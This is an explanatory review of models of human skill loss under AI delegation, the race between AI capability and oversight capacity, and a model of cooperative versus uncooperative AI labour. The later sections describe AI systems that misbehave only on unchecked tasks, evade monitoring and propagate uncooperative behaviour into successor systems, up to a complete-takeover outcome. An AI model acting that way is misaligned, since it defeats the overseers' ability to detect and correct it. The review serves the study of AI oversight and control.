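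Practice helps because it keeps the factor 1 − D above zero, so learning never stops completely. AI breakdowns have the same effect, so final human skill is lowest when AI never fails. It is 0.127 in that case, compared with 0.346 when AI is unavailable a quarter of the time.

In the equations, if delegation stays at 80%, people learn at a rate of at most 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01 and forget at 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024, so almost no skill survives. Lasting skill requires people to do at least 37.5% of tasks themselves. Across the cases that the modellers compared, the equations gave between 46% and 152% more skill loss than the agent-based simulation. They attribute this to the equations treating everyone as the average person, whereas in the simulation some people delegate little, stay skilled and raise the average. This is plausible, but some of the difference may come from a simulation setting called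 scope, the share of tasks that AI can take over, which is 0.7 in these runs and appears in neither printed equation.

An average also doesn't show how skill is distributed, which can matter for control. A skill level of 0.3 could mean that everyone is poor at checking AI or that three people in ten are excellent at it. A society with a few excellent checkers might be able to oversee its most important systems, though it would depend heavily on them.

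The paper's own equation doesn't support its strongest claim, that the loss of skill is practically irreversible. The paper says that after people stop using AI, going from no skill back to half takes about 2,000 time steps. Solving the equation gives about 92, and a sensitivity test elsewhere in the paper gives 78. Losing 95% of full skill under complete delegation takes 100 steps, so relearning is roughly as fast as forgetting. In this model, people stay dependent because they keep delegating, and a society that stopped would recover its skill.

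A related model has a trap that is harder to escape. In *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, Battu (2026) assumes that rebuilding a skill gets disproportionately harder as less of it remains, because mentors and established routines disappear along with it. With Battu's parameter values, skill settles at about 50% if people spend just over half their effort exploring problems themselves, and collapses to zero if they spend just under half. Cutting AI use afterwards does not restore it. If the learning term rose in proportion to skill, as it roughly does in *The enrichment paradox*, skill would be 75% at the same level of effort and would decline smoothly. The collapse therefore depends on the exponent that relates learning to remaining skill, which nobody has measured.

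### Calculators and single data points

*The enrichment paradox* presents pocket calculators as a technology that its model correctly identifies as safe. A calculator is better at arithmetic than any person, so K is about 1, and at that value the only outcome the printed equations allow is one with no skill. Calculators count as safe because the paper assigns them a scope of 0.01, compared with 0.60 for slavery in ancient Rome and 0.80 for AI in 2030. The paper describes these values as order-of-magnitude estimates. The comparison restates the reasonable intuition that losing one narrow skill is survivable, but does not test it.

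The forgetting rates have a little more support. For each of four fields, the modellers took one observed decline and solved for the β that reproduces it. For example, a 17% drop in exam scores after four sessions with GPT-4 gives a β of 0.047 per session. They acknowledge that one free parameter can always match one number. Some of the observed declines are also questionable. In aviation, they treat the 38% of pilots who failed a test as a 38% loss of skill, and for satellite navigation they turn a correlation into a 30% decline.

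They also fit the skill equation to school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. The fit is close (R² = 0.946) with only three parameters, not counting the starting score the equation needs for each country. But internet adoption is a poor proxy for delegating mathematics, and much else changed in schools over those two decades. The modellers say the evidence supports their decay rates but not the threshold or the two stable outcomes.

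### The gap between doing and checking

Skill loss becomes a control problem when people can no longer check what AI does. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, compare two costs for every task. Firms automate a task if AI does it for less than a person's wage, and more computing power keeps lowering that cost. They have a person check the result only if checking costs less than they are willing to pay. The cost of checking is

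w·t/S

where w is the expert's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to show, and S is the expert's accumulated experience. A programming error may show within seconds, but a bad investment can take years. The share of tasks that AI can do profitably, minus the share that people can afford to check, is the measurability gap.

The gap widens from both sides. Computing power increases the first share, and the second shrinks because automation takes away the routine work from which people learn. With R for time spent on routine work, P for deliberate practice and q for the rate at which experience fades,

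dS/dt = R + P − qS

Experience settles at (R + P)/q. Catalini and colleagues call the loss of routine work the "Missing Junior Loop", because beginners who never do the work can't become the experts who check it. They use the term "Codifier's Curse" for the problem facing the remaining experts, whose corrections become training data for the AI systems that replace them.

Alignment, meaning how closely AI output follows human intentions, also needs upkeep in this model. It rises with the time V that people spend on steering and checking and falls as the gap G widens. It settles at V/(V + ηG), where η measures how fast unchecked systems drift. The output that is both unverified and misaligned is then

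(1 − alignment) × (1 − verified share) × AI labour

With an alignment of 0.9, a verified share of 0.6 and 100 units of AI labour, this gives 0.1 × 0.4 × 100 = 4 units.

A worked example shows how decaying expertise changes that figure. Suppose AI can already do every task profitably, so the gap is the share of tasks people can't afford to check. With R = 0.5, P = 0.1, V = 0.3 and q = 0.1 a year, experience is 6. Suppose this makes 60% of tasks affordable to check, and that η is such that alignment settles at 0.9. If automation then cuts routine work from 0.5 to 0.2, experience falls toward 3, reaching 4.1 after ten years. In the long run, the verified share halves to 0.3, alignment falls to 0.84, and the same 100 units of AI labour produce 11.4 units of unverified, misaligned output instead of 4. If AI labour also grows tenfold, the figure is 114.

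The multiplication assumes that misaligned work is spread evenly over checked and unchecked tasks, and that checks catch all of it. If AI systems did misaligned work only on unchecked tasks, the first example would give 10 units instead of 4.

The results also depend heavily on two other assumptions. The first is that people gain experience from routine work and practice but never from checking AI's output. If they learned as much from checking as from doing the work, and spent the time freed from routine work on checking, their experience would not fall. The second assumption is that wages are fixed. In an extension, Catalini and colleagues let experts' pay rise faster than their experience. The cost of checking then rises with expertise, so less experienced people would be cheaper checkers, which reverses the main result. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate any of these parameters from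 data, so the model shows how the parts could interact but not how large the gap is.

Their main remedy for lost experience is deliberate practice, which in the example would have to rise from 0.1 to 0.4 to replace the lost routine work. They think this remedy is limited, because if a simulator can reproduce a task perfectly for training people, AI can learn the task from it too.

### Experiments on people who use AI

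*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the problem of checking AI work, a randomised trial with 52 programmers. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a software library that was new to them, and half of them had an AI assistant. All then took a quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the others, with the largest gap on questions about finding errors in code. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks. Shen and Tamkin chose the quiz questions to test skills needed to supervise AI, because someone who can't read or debug code can't tell whether an AI system wrote it correctly.

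*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments on simpler tasks. Some participants had an AI assistant for a series of problems, then lost it without warning and were given three more problems. The control group worked without the assistant throughout.

| Task | People analysed | Solved alone after using AI | Solved alone, control group |
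|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 305 | 57% | 74% |
| Fractions, improved version | 585 | 71% | 77% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% |

The first result overstates the effect. Liu and colleagues had excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants could pass this screening if they had an AI assistant. The improved version of the experiment screened everyone before giving anyone access to the AI, and the difference shrank from 17 points to 6. The sessions also lasted only about 15 minutes, and participants were paid the same whether or not they solved the problems. A test given immediately after the AI is removed can't distinguish lost skill from annoyance at losing a helpful tool.

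Some effects of using AI last beyond the session. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 85% of students who had worked without AI could accurately recall a line of their own code straight afterwards, compared with 48% of those who had used it. At a later test, 41% of the AI group could not recall any line, compared with 4% of the others. A person who has to answer for code needs to know what is in it, even though it is unsurprising that people forget code somebody else wrote.

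All of these people were learning or solving short exercises. Evidence that AI makes experts lose skills they already have is much weaker, and most of it comes from colonoscopy. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Polish study of 19 experienced doctors. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics introduced an AI system that points out growths, and in 22.4% of examinations done without AI in the three months after its introduction. *The enrichment paradox* takes its forgetting rate for medicine from this drop. However, *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and that related measures did not fall significantly.

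*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a newer trial, did not find a loss of skill after AI use. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The six experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before and 27.2% after, a difference well within the range expected by chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved while they had AI, but after adjustment for patient differences, their performance afterwards was about the same as before. The trial is small, and since AI did not measurably help the experienced doctors, they may never have relied on it. Still, a forgetting rate calculated from this trial would be indistinguishable from zero.

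The evidence therefore fits the Missing Junior Loop better than it fits rapid forgetting among experts. If that holds up, the ability to check AI work would decline mostly as today's experts retire, which could take decades and would give little warning. It would decline faster if firms hired fewer beginners, as some already appear to be doing.

### AI as a teacher and as a checker

In *The enrichment paradox*, people lose practice with every task they do with AI. Several experiments contradict this. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand school pupils. Access to ordinary GPT-4 raised their scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. In a trial by Contractor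 and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In a trial by Kumar and colleagues, 968 people practised empathic communication while AI evaluated them, and improved by 0.98 standard deviations. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also reports no harm after researchers removed the assistant, and modest gains for less educated participants.

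How people use AI seems to explain much of the difference. In the improved fractions experiment, those who had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone, compared with 76% of those who had asked for hints and 77% of the control group. Shen and Tamkin found average quiz scores of 65% to 86% for three ways of using the assistant that kept programmers thinking, such as asking for explanations, and 24% to 39% for three others. These people chose how to use AI, so the more motivated may have chosen better. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 competitive programmers and also distinguished AI that replaces practice from AI that supports it. Two programmers can produce the same AI-assisted work but differ in what they have learned.

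A better model would let AI either help or harm learning. Battu's model does, and in it AI that helps people explore raises their skill. But people may not use even a good teaching tool to learn. In the fractions experiment, 61% of those with an assistant said they had used it mainly to get answers, and a worker with a deadline has more reason to do so than a volunteer. Managers could also fail to notice that workers are learning less, because people's performance with AI overstates how well they do once it is gone, as Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) found in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*.

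*The enrichment paradox* models two skills to test whether people can use the time AI saves them to become good at something else. Total skill rises modestly if AI is good at only one of the skills and people spend all the freed time on the other, but people lose both skills once AI is good at both. Fan concludes that the existing evidence doesn't support claims about whole populations, because the trials that measure learning are small and the large records of AI use don't measure what users can do alone.

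AI can also help with checking. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of work that is much easier to check than to produce. Tools that show what an AI system did, or reveal its mistakes sooner, make more tasks practical to check even if human expertise stays the same. They warn about AI that checks AI without people, because a checker that resembles the system it checks may miss the same errors. They represent this by multiplying the drift rate η by a penalty much larger than 1.

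The effect of that penalty depends on how many of the new checks work. In the earlier example with 4 units of unverified, misaligned output, suppose AI checkers raise the apparently verified share from 60% to 95% and the penalty is 10. If the extra checks work, the gap shrinks to 0.05 and the unverified, misaligned output falls to 0.6 units. If they catch nothing, the true gap stays at 0.4, alignment drops to 0.47 and that output rises to 21 units. Catalini and colleagues call AI-led verification an "illusion", but they assume the size of the penalty instead of measuring how often an AI system and its checker make the same mistake.

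## Whether oversight can keep pace with capability

If AI systems can do some of the checking, oversight capacity can grow along with capability, and the question is which grows faster. The simplest models represent each as a single stock.

### The capability-control gap

In symbols, the capability-control gap of Sienicki and Sienicki is

G = C_AI − C_control

where C_AI counts only what AI systems can do that has serious consequences. The gap widens whenever capability gains more units per year than control does. This follows from the subtraction and is no evidence that it is happening.

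Whether control is adequate depends on the size of the gap as well as its trend. If the safeguards for some use of AI are good enough while the gap stays below 15, control remains adequate as the gap widens from 2 to 10, but is still inadequate after the gap narrows from 30 to 20. Sienicki and Sienicki give no value for this threshold. They add that some uses may need several thresholds, because a total can rise while one critical safeguard gets worse.

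Subtracting one index from the other also requires a common unit, and putting both on a scale from 0 to 1 does not provide one. A modeller would have to express capability as the demands it places on particular safeguards. For example, the model could compare the number of decisions that need review each day with the number that reviewers can handle.

If developers make a major change to a system every two months but need three months to assess each one, they must either postpone some releases or go ahead before finishing the assessment. Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models in November 2026 so that safety measures could keep up.

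### A race with a fixed budget

Li and colleagues write an equation for each side of the race. A fixed share θ of AI labour works on oversight and the rest works on capability. With A for capability and S for oversight capacity,

dA/dt = c·A^(1−β)·[(1−θ)A]^λ

dS/dt = c_S·S^(1−β_S)·(θA)^λ_S

The first line is the usual growth equation with part of the labour removed. The second has the same form, but oversight research has its own returns to labour, λ_S, and its own rate at which progress gets harder, β_S. The constants c and c_S set the speed of progress in each equation. Capability explodes if e = λ − β is positive.

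Both fields gain labour as capability grows, but an explosion leaves less and less time to use it. Each doubling of capability takes 2^(−e) times as long as the last, while the extra labour multiplies the pace of oversight research by 2^λ_S, before allowing for rising difficulty. Each doubling therefore leaves room for 2^(λ_S − e) times as much oversight research as the one before. If λ_S is smaller than e, these contributions shrink toward zero, and oversight capacity approaches a ceiling while capability goes to infinity. If λ_S is larger than e, oversight capacity eventually grows in proportion to

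A^((λ_S − e)/β_S)

Oversight keeps pace if this exponent is at least 1, which requires λ_S − β_S to be at least as large as λ − β. A larger budget share θ multiplies oversight capacity by a constant and postpones the explosion, but it does not change the exponent.

The next table uses the earlier estimates for AI research, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so e = 0.39. The oversight values are invented. The last column gives the fraction of the control margin (oversight capacity divided by capability) that remains after each further 100-fold rise in capability late in the explosion.

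| λ_S | β_S | Oversight capacity | Margin remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | Approaches a ceiling | 1% |
| 1 | 1 | Grows as A^0.61 | 17% |
| 1.40 | 1.01 | Grows as A | 100% |
| 1.5 | 1 | Grows as A^1.11 | 166% |

The budget affects the long-run outcome only in the third row, where λ_S − β_S exactly equals λ − β and the margin settles at a level that depends on θ. For example, if both fields have exponents of 2 and 1 and equal speed constants, the margin settles at about 0.01 when a tenth of the labour goes to oversight and at 1 when half does.

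### A worked case

Suppose capability A has the exponents λ = 2 and β = 1, and oversight capacity S has λ_S = 1.5 and β_S = 1. Then dA/dt is proportional to A² and dS/dt to A^1.5, so dS/dA is proportional to A^(−0.5) and S grows as the square root of A. When capability rises 100-fold, oversight capacity rises tenfold and the margin falls to a tenth.

The theorem of Li and colleagues gives the same answer. Near the explosion, the margin is proportional to the remaining time raised to the power (e − e_S)/(e·β_S), where e_S = λ_S − β_S. Here that power is (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5. Capability is inversely proportional to the remaining time, so when capability rises 100-fold, the remaining time falls to a hundredth and the margin falls to √0.01 = 0.1 of its earlier value.

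The table shows how the budget affects the margin, comparing the case where a tenth of the labour works on oversight with two larger shares. A and S both start at 1, and c_S is chosen so that S equals the square root of A at the one-tenth share.

| Capability | 10% on oversight | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.33 | 3.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.036 | 0.36 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0010 | 0.0036 | 0.036 |

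In the last two rows, every column falls to about a tenth of its previous value for each 100-fold rise in capability, as the theorem predicts. But with half the labour on oversight, the margin stays above its starting value until capability has risen about 1,240-fold, so it would never fall below that value if capability levelled off at 1,000 times its present level. The explosion also takes more than three times as long to arrive as it does with a tenth of labour on oversight. The theorem describes a limit at infinite capability, which no real system reaches, and Li and colleagues warn against reading it as proof that fixed safety spending is useless.

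### When capability grows without exploding

A developer could also move more labour to oversight as capability rises. Li and colleagues calculate that, with the estimated exponents for AI research, the explosion would become ordinary exponential growth if the developer moved 47% of the labour out of capability research by the time capability had risen tenfold, and 85% by the time it had risen a thousandfold.

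Their example shows that this may not be enough. Capability again has exponents of 2 and 1, and the share of labour left for capability research is A^(−0.5). The growth equation becomes dA/dt = (A^(−0.5)·A)² = A, so capability grows exponentially. Oversight has λ_S = 1 and β_S = 2, so dS/dt = θA/S, and S again eventually grows as the square root of A. Starting from A = S = 1, the margin has fallen to 0.13 when capability reaches 100, even though 90% of labour then goes to oversight.

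Moving the labour still helps a lot. If the share were fixed at 10%, with the same exponents, the margin at that point would be 0.015, and capability would have reached that point almost four times as fast.

Oversight falls behind in the example because oversight research gets harder so quickly. With the worked case's oversight exponents of 1.5 and 1, the same movement of labour would make oversight (S) grow as A^1.5, faster than capability (A). With the example's exponents, oversight keeps pace only if the labour in capability research stops growing, so that capability grows by a fixed amount each year instead of a fixed percentage. Li and colleagues leave open which changing share of labour would be best.

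### Whether oversight has to grow in proportion

A ratio implies that AI systems ten times as capable need ten times as much oversight. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, assumes a much weaker requirement. In that model, the hazard, meaning the chance per month of permanently losing control, is

hazard = (danger at the current capability) × exp(−S)

where S is safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard at every later date. If danger doubled whenever capability doubled, S would need to grow by only 0.69 per doubling, which is far less than in proportion.

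The margin can worsen over a run even though the hazard ends lower than it started. In the worked case with a tenth of the labour on oversight, suppose the hazard is proportional to A and halves with each unit of S. The margin then falls throughout, while the hazard starts at 0.5, peaks at about 1.1 when capability has risen roughly eightfold, and is down to 0.1 when capability has risen 100-fold.

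In Gan's model, how a company divides its computing power, and when, matters a great deal because the dangerous period is finite. The period lasts 18 months at full speed, with 5% of computing power on safety research, 50% on capability research and 45% serving customers. The assumed probability of catastrophe is 75%. Moving computing power from customers to safety, especially in the early months, cuts this to 51%, but customers lose 11.5% of the value they would have received in the period. Early safety research helps more because the knowledge it produces reduces all the risk that follows.

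Gan takes the 75% probability of catastrophe from a judgement by the AI Futures Project, and bases the productivity of safety research on another of its judgements, that a 12-month pause would lower the probability to 40%. Gan also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. In a version of the model where it continues, a constant allocation with the same budget leaves the probability of catastrophe at 99%.

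A threshold is another alternative to a ratio. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses a model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which a developer is safe if its "safety range", the highest capability it can handle safely, exceeds the capability it has reached. If oversight capacity is measured this way, it has the same unit as capability, and a developer is safe whenever oversight capacity divided by capability is above 1. The developer is therefore safe even as that figure falls from 10 to 2, and unsafe even as it rises from 0.1 to 0.5.

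### What the ratio leaves out

Without a common unit, whether the margin grows or shrinks can depend on the scale the modeller chooses. In the worked case, S grows as the square root of A. A modeller who measured oversight by the square of S would find it kept pace exactly, though nothing about the AI systems or their overseers had changed. Li and colleagues call the use of S/A to judge oversight "a modelling assumption, not a theorem about alignment".

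Oversight capacity also differs from the oversight people carry out. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines an oversight gap as the oversight that AI research needs minus the oversight it gets. If a company needs 80 units of checking, could do 100, and does only 50 to save money, it has enough capacity but still has an oversight gap of 30 units.

Automation can increase or decrease each of these quantities. AI systems leave detailed logs that make their work easier to audit than a person's, and they may eventually make fewer mistakes, which would reduce the need for checking. But they also produce more experiments and code to review, and each decision matters more when progress is fast. A single stock S that grows with AI labour represents the added capacity, but not changes in how much checking is needed or the decision to skip checks.

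### Measuring the exponents

Li and colleagues recommend measuring λ_S and β_S alongside the oversight budget, but there may be no single pair of values to measure. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues had AI systems supervise one another and found that how much overseers gained from greater general capability differed a lot between tasks.

Steady growth would also hide λ_S − β_S, the difference that decides the race. If oversight labour grows at a constant rate, S eventually grows λ_S/β_S times as fast, so data from such a period reveal only the ratio of the two exponents. Exponents of 1.5 and 1 would produce the same record as exponents of 3 and 2. Against capability exponents of 2 and 1, however, oversight falls behind with the first pair and keeps pace with the second. To tell the pairs apart, researchers would need a period in which the amount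 of oversight labour changed abruptly and an agreed measure of what that labour produced.

Companies have only begun to publish data on the inputs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and where computing power goes. Safety work used about 6% of the company's research computing power in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). This share is not the θ of the race equations. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so the figure does not measure total effort, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

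The oversight figures are also hard to interpret. IT之家 also reports that Anthropic's monitoring flags around 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of these reach human reviewers. A fall in either number could mean AI systems were behaving better or the monitoring was catching less misbehavior.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest more direct measures of whether oversight is keeping pace with capability, such as how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capability research, and reviews of past work to see how often errors escaped oversight. They suspect that safety research may be harder to speed up because its progress is harder to measure.

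### Moving labour and buying time

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes two economic models, by Jones and by Aschenbrenner, in which the share of inventors working on safety rises without any rule requiring it. As people in these models get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives while survival remains as valuable as ever, so society moves inventors from ordinary technology to safety.

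*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a formula from work by Aschenbrenner and Trammell in which the hazard is proportional to C^a·x^b, where C is consumption and x is the share of output not spent on safety. With the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 2, a 100-fold rise in consumption leaves the hazard unchanged if x falls from 100% to 10%. Risk can therefore rise for a while and then decline, unless people fail to coordinate. Gan's model instead favours early spending, partly because it treats the danger as temporary.

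In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that spending more on safety would not be enough, and called for slower capability growth "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". His November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) says that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety, which would raise θ in the race equations.

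Slowing down helps in the equations, because oversight (S) keeps growing while capability (A) stays fixed. Suppose the explosion in the worked case comes after 24 months, with a tenth of the labour on oversight. If developers freeze capability at 10, oversight needs about ten months to bring the margin back to 1. If they freeze it at 100, oversight needs only about four months, because far more AI labour is available. But capability goes from 10 to 100 in about nine weeks, so developers who wait for the later pause could easily miss it.

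Lifland is much less optimistic. He and his colleagues think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up safety research. The race equations give four months because they count all AI labour assigned to oversight as useful research and require no human labour.

If a fixed number of human experts did all the oversight research at the speed it had at the start of the run, the pause at 100 would have to last almost 400 years to bring the margin back to 1. The pause would have to last only about 25 years to bring the hazard back to its starting level, under the same halving rule as before.

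## Cooperative and uncooperative AI as competing workforces

EleutherAI's governability model drops the race equations' assumption that every AI system assigned to oversight works honestly. In the model, some of the AI labour that builds the next generation of AI helps people oversee that generation, and some works against them. Each kind of labour tends to produce more of its own kind.

### Two pools of labour

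Cooperative labour makes future systems easier to oversee and correct, while uncooperative labour, which a mature audit would flag, makes them harder to oversee and correct. The model classifies labour by task rather than by system, so an AI system that misbehaves in one task out of twenty adds 95% of its work to the cooperative pool and 5% to the uncooperative one. Human developers also contribute a constant amount of labour.

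Several processes change the balance between the pools:

- Leakage happens when people or cooperative AI systems overlook something in training, and the next generation misbehaves more than they intended. Leakage runs only one way, because EleutherAI assumes that mistakes rarely make an uncooperative system cooperative.
- Self-propagation is the production of uncooperative AI by uncooperative AI. It can be deliberate, or happen simply because new training pipelines inherit a lot from old ones.
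- Detection and repair moves labour out of the uncooperative pool. Developers first have to notice and document a kind of misbehaviour, and only then can they fix it.
- Growing opacity makes detection harder. Part of it comes with automation, since a large automated research project is harder to check than a single assistant. Uncooperative systems add the rest by evading detection, which the model treats as a single rate.

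Repair can also waste labour. A filter that blocks a bad output discards the work, whereas retraining ideally leaves an equally capable system that now cooperates. In the central setting, 70% of repaired labour is lost and 30% joins the cooperative pool.

### A clock that runs on AI labour

The model measures time by the ratio of AI labour to human labour. At a ratio of 1, which EleutherAI calls parity, removing the AI would halve the speed of AI development. The model's runs start at 0.2, based on an estimate that AI makes developers about 20% faster. Parity is 2.3 doublings from there, or about a year if AI labour doubles every five months. If the AI Futures Project is right that AI was making progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast by November 2026, the ratio there had reached 0.7 by that date.

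This clock spares the modellers a takeoff forecast. Suppose the uncooperative pool grows at a rate v·U and the cooperative pool at v·C, where v is the overall speed of AI development, and U and C depend only on how labour is divided and how well developers detect misbehaviour. The uncooperative fraction of new labour is then

vU/(vU + vC) = U/(U + C)

and v cancels. A fast takeoff and a slow one take the uncooperative share through exactly the same values, but on different dates. If the share is 12% when AI labour is 20 times human labour, it is 12% there whether the journey took two years or ten.

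Takeoff speed no longer cancels out if the model includes anything that runs on calendar time. If a law takes two years to pass, AI labour grows 28-fold in the meantime with a doubling time of five months, but only fivefold with a doubling time of ten months. Adding political delays to this model would therefore make its results depend on the takeoff forecast again.

### The equations

Let q be the uncooperative share of AI labour and h the ratio of human to AI labour. A prime marks the change per unit of the clock, where one unit is a rise in AI labour by a factor of 2.72, or about 1.44 doublings. Human labour is constant, so its relative weight shrinks as AI labour grows:

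h′ = −h

The uncooperative share moves toward the uncooperative fraction of new labour:

q′ = γ·(U/(U + C) − q)

The turnover rate γ is 1.75, which assumes that a major model release about every six months replaces half of whatever shapes AI behaviour. Changing γ affects how quickly q settles but not the value it settles at.

New labour depends on G, the uncooperative labour that would appear if nobody repaired anything:

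G = k(1 − q) + k_h·h + r·q

U = (1 − O)·G

C = (1 − k)(1 − q) + (1 − k_h)·h + (1 − δ)·O·G

Here k is leakage from cooperative AI, k_h is leakage from human work, and r is how well uncooperative labour reproduces compared with cooperative labour. O is the fraction of misbehaviour that is repaired, and δ is the part of repaired labour that is lost.

The repaired fraction changes during a run. The model tracks three stocks per unit of AI labour: documented problems that still need a fix (b), repaired problems (s), and problems that escape detection (e).

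b′ = M − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = E − e

O = s/(b + s + e)

M is new detection work by people and cooperative AI, E is new opacity, and ρ is the speed of repair. The last term in each of the first three lines accounts for a fixed stock covering less as AI labour grows. E is part of an important feedback loop, in which more uncooperative labour leads to more evasion, which lowers O and lets more uncooperative labour through.

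| Quantity | Central value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour that developers observe | 2.5% of tasks | OpenAI's monitoring of real use, Google DeepMind's simulated tests |
| Fraction of misbehaviour they detect | 50% | Judgement, after tests that caught between 30% and 90% |
| True uncooperative share at the start | 5% | 2.5% divided by 50% |
| Leakage, k and k_h | 0.062 | Solved so that the model matches today's share |
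| Repair speed, ρ | 1.27 | How fast known misbehaviour declined in five Anthropic model reports |
| Relative self-propagation, r | 1 | Assumption |
| Evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | Judgement |
| Repaired labour that is lost, δ | 0.7 | Rule of thumb |

When the two stocks are in balance and ρ is 1.27, developers have repaired ρ/(1 + ρ), or 56%, of the problems they know about. They know of half of all misbehaviour, so O starts at 28%.

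### A case to solve by hand

The long-run behaviour is easier to see without human labour (h = 0), with equal propagation (r = 1), no lost labour (δ = 0) and a constant O. Suppose 5 of 100 units of AI labour are uncooperative, with k = 0.1 and O = 0.3. The 95 cooperative units produce 9.5 units of uncooperative labour and the 5 uncooperative units reproduce themselves, for a total of 14.5. Repair makes 30% of these cooperative, leaving about 10.2 uncooperative units. If the whole workforce turns over each round, uncooperative labour rises to 13.4 units in the next round and 15.4 in the one after.

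The share stops rising when it reproduces itself exactly, which happens at

q = (1 − O)k / (O + k(1 − O))

For these numbers, that is 0.07/0.37, or 19%. Halving leakage to 0.05 lowers it to 10%, while keeping leakage at 0.1 and raising the repaired fraction to 0.5 lowers it to 9%.

The uncooperative share ends up at almost twice the 10% leakage rate, even though repair catches some of the leakage, because uncooperative labour produces more uncooperative labour. The next table changes only r. For each value of r, the long-run uncooperative share q solves q(1 − q + rq) = (1 − O)(k(1 − q) + rq).

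| Relative self-propagation r | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 19% |
| 1.2 | 25% |
| 1.5 | 35% |

Between the last two rows, the uncooperative pool also becomes able to sustain itself without further leakage. Each unit of uncooperative labour leaves (1 − O)r successors, compared with one for each unit of cooperative labour. While (1 − O)r is below 1, the uncooperative pool would die out if leakage stopped. With O = 0.3, it passes 1 at r = 1.43.

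### Why the central run ends at 25%

In EleutherAI's central run, the uncooperative share starts at 5% and settles at about 25%, well above the 10% line for high risk. The hand formula gives 14% with the run's starting values (k = 0.062 and O = 0.28). Solving the full equations shows that, as the uncooperative pool grows, the fraction of misbehaviour that developers detect falls from 50% to about 34%, and the repaired fraction falls from 28% to 19%. With the repaired fraction at 19%, the hand formula gives 21%. The remaining four points arise because most repaired labour is lost instead of joining the cooperative side.

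The share rises slowly, with no abrupt change at parity or at any other point that could be called a handover from people to AI. If AI labour keeps doubling every five months, the share crosses 10% roughly 1.4 years after parity, when AI labour is about ten times human labour. It passes 20% only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour, more than five years after parity.

The uncooperative share of AI labour stabilises at 25% when leakage is 0.062, but raising leakage to about 0.08 in the same equations makes the share grow slowly until all AI labour is uncooperative. EleutherAI's estimates of leakage from human work range from 0.062 to 0.083, and it assumes that AI work leaks at the same rate. Its estimates therefore allow both a bad but stable outcome and a complete takeover.

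The modellers don't trust either result as a description of what would happen, because the equations don't account for the possibility that a large uncooperative pool might openly fight the cooperative one or be too big for it to police. The modellers therefore put little weight on how far a run goes above 10%.

### What keeps the share below 10%

EleutherAI also changes one thing at a time and looks for the point at which the central run becomes safe:

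| What changes | Central value | Value needed for a share below 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from AI work | 0.062 | About half as much |
| Relative self-propagation | 1 | Below 0.7 |
| Evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | Below 0.7 |
| Monitoring effort | Today's | About three times as much |
| Repair speed | 1.27 | About six times as fast |

Even if developers fixed every detected problem instantly, the share would still be about 8%, because they cannot fix what they have not detected. Improving only the human side, for example by reducing people's mistakes or starting from a lower share, has no lasting effect. Human work makes up a shrinking part of the total, so the share gradually returns to the same level.

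From the monitoring result, EleutherAI concludes that safety investment should roughly triple, which assumes that tripling the effort triples the monitoring. But when comparing its model with the scenario *AI 2027*, EleutherAI considers it plausible that research output grows with the square root of effort. On that assumption, tripling the output would take nine times the effort.

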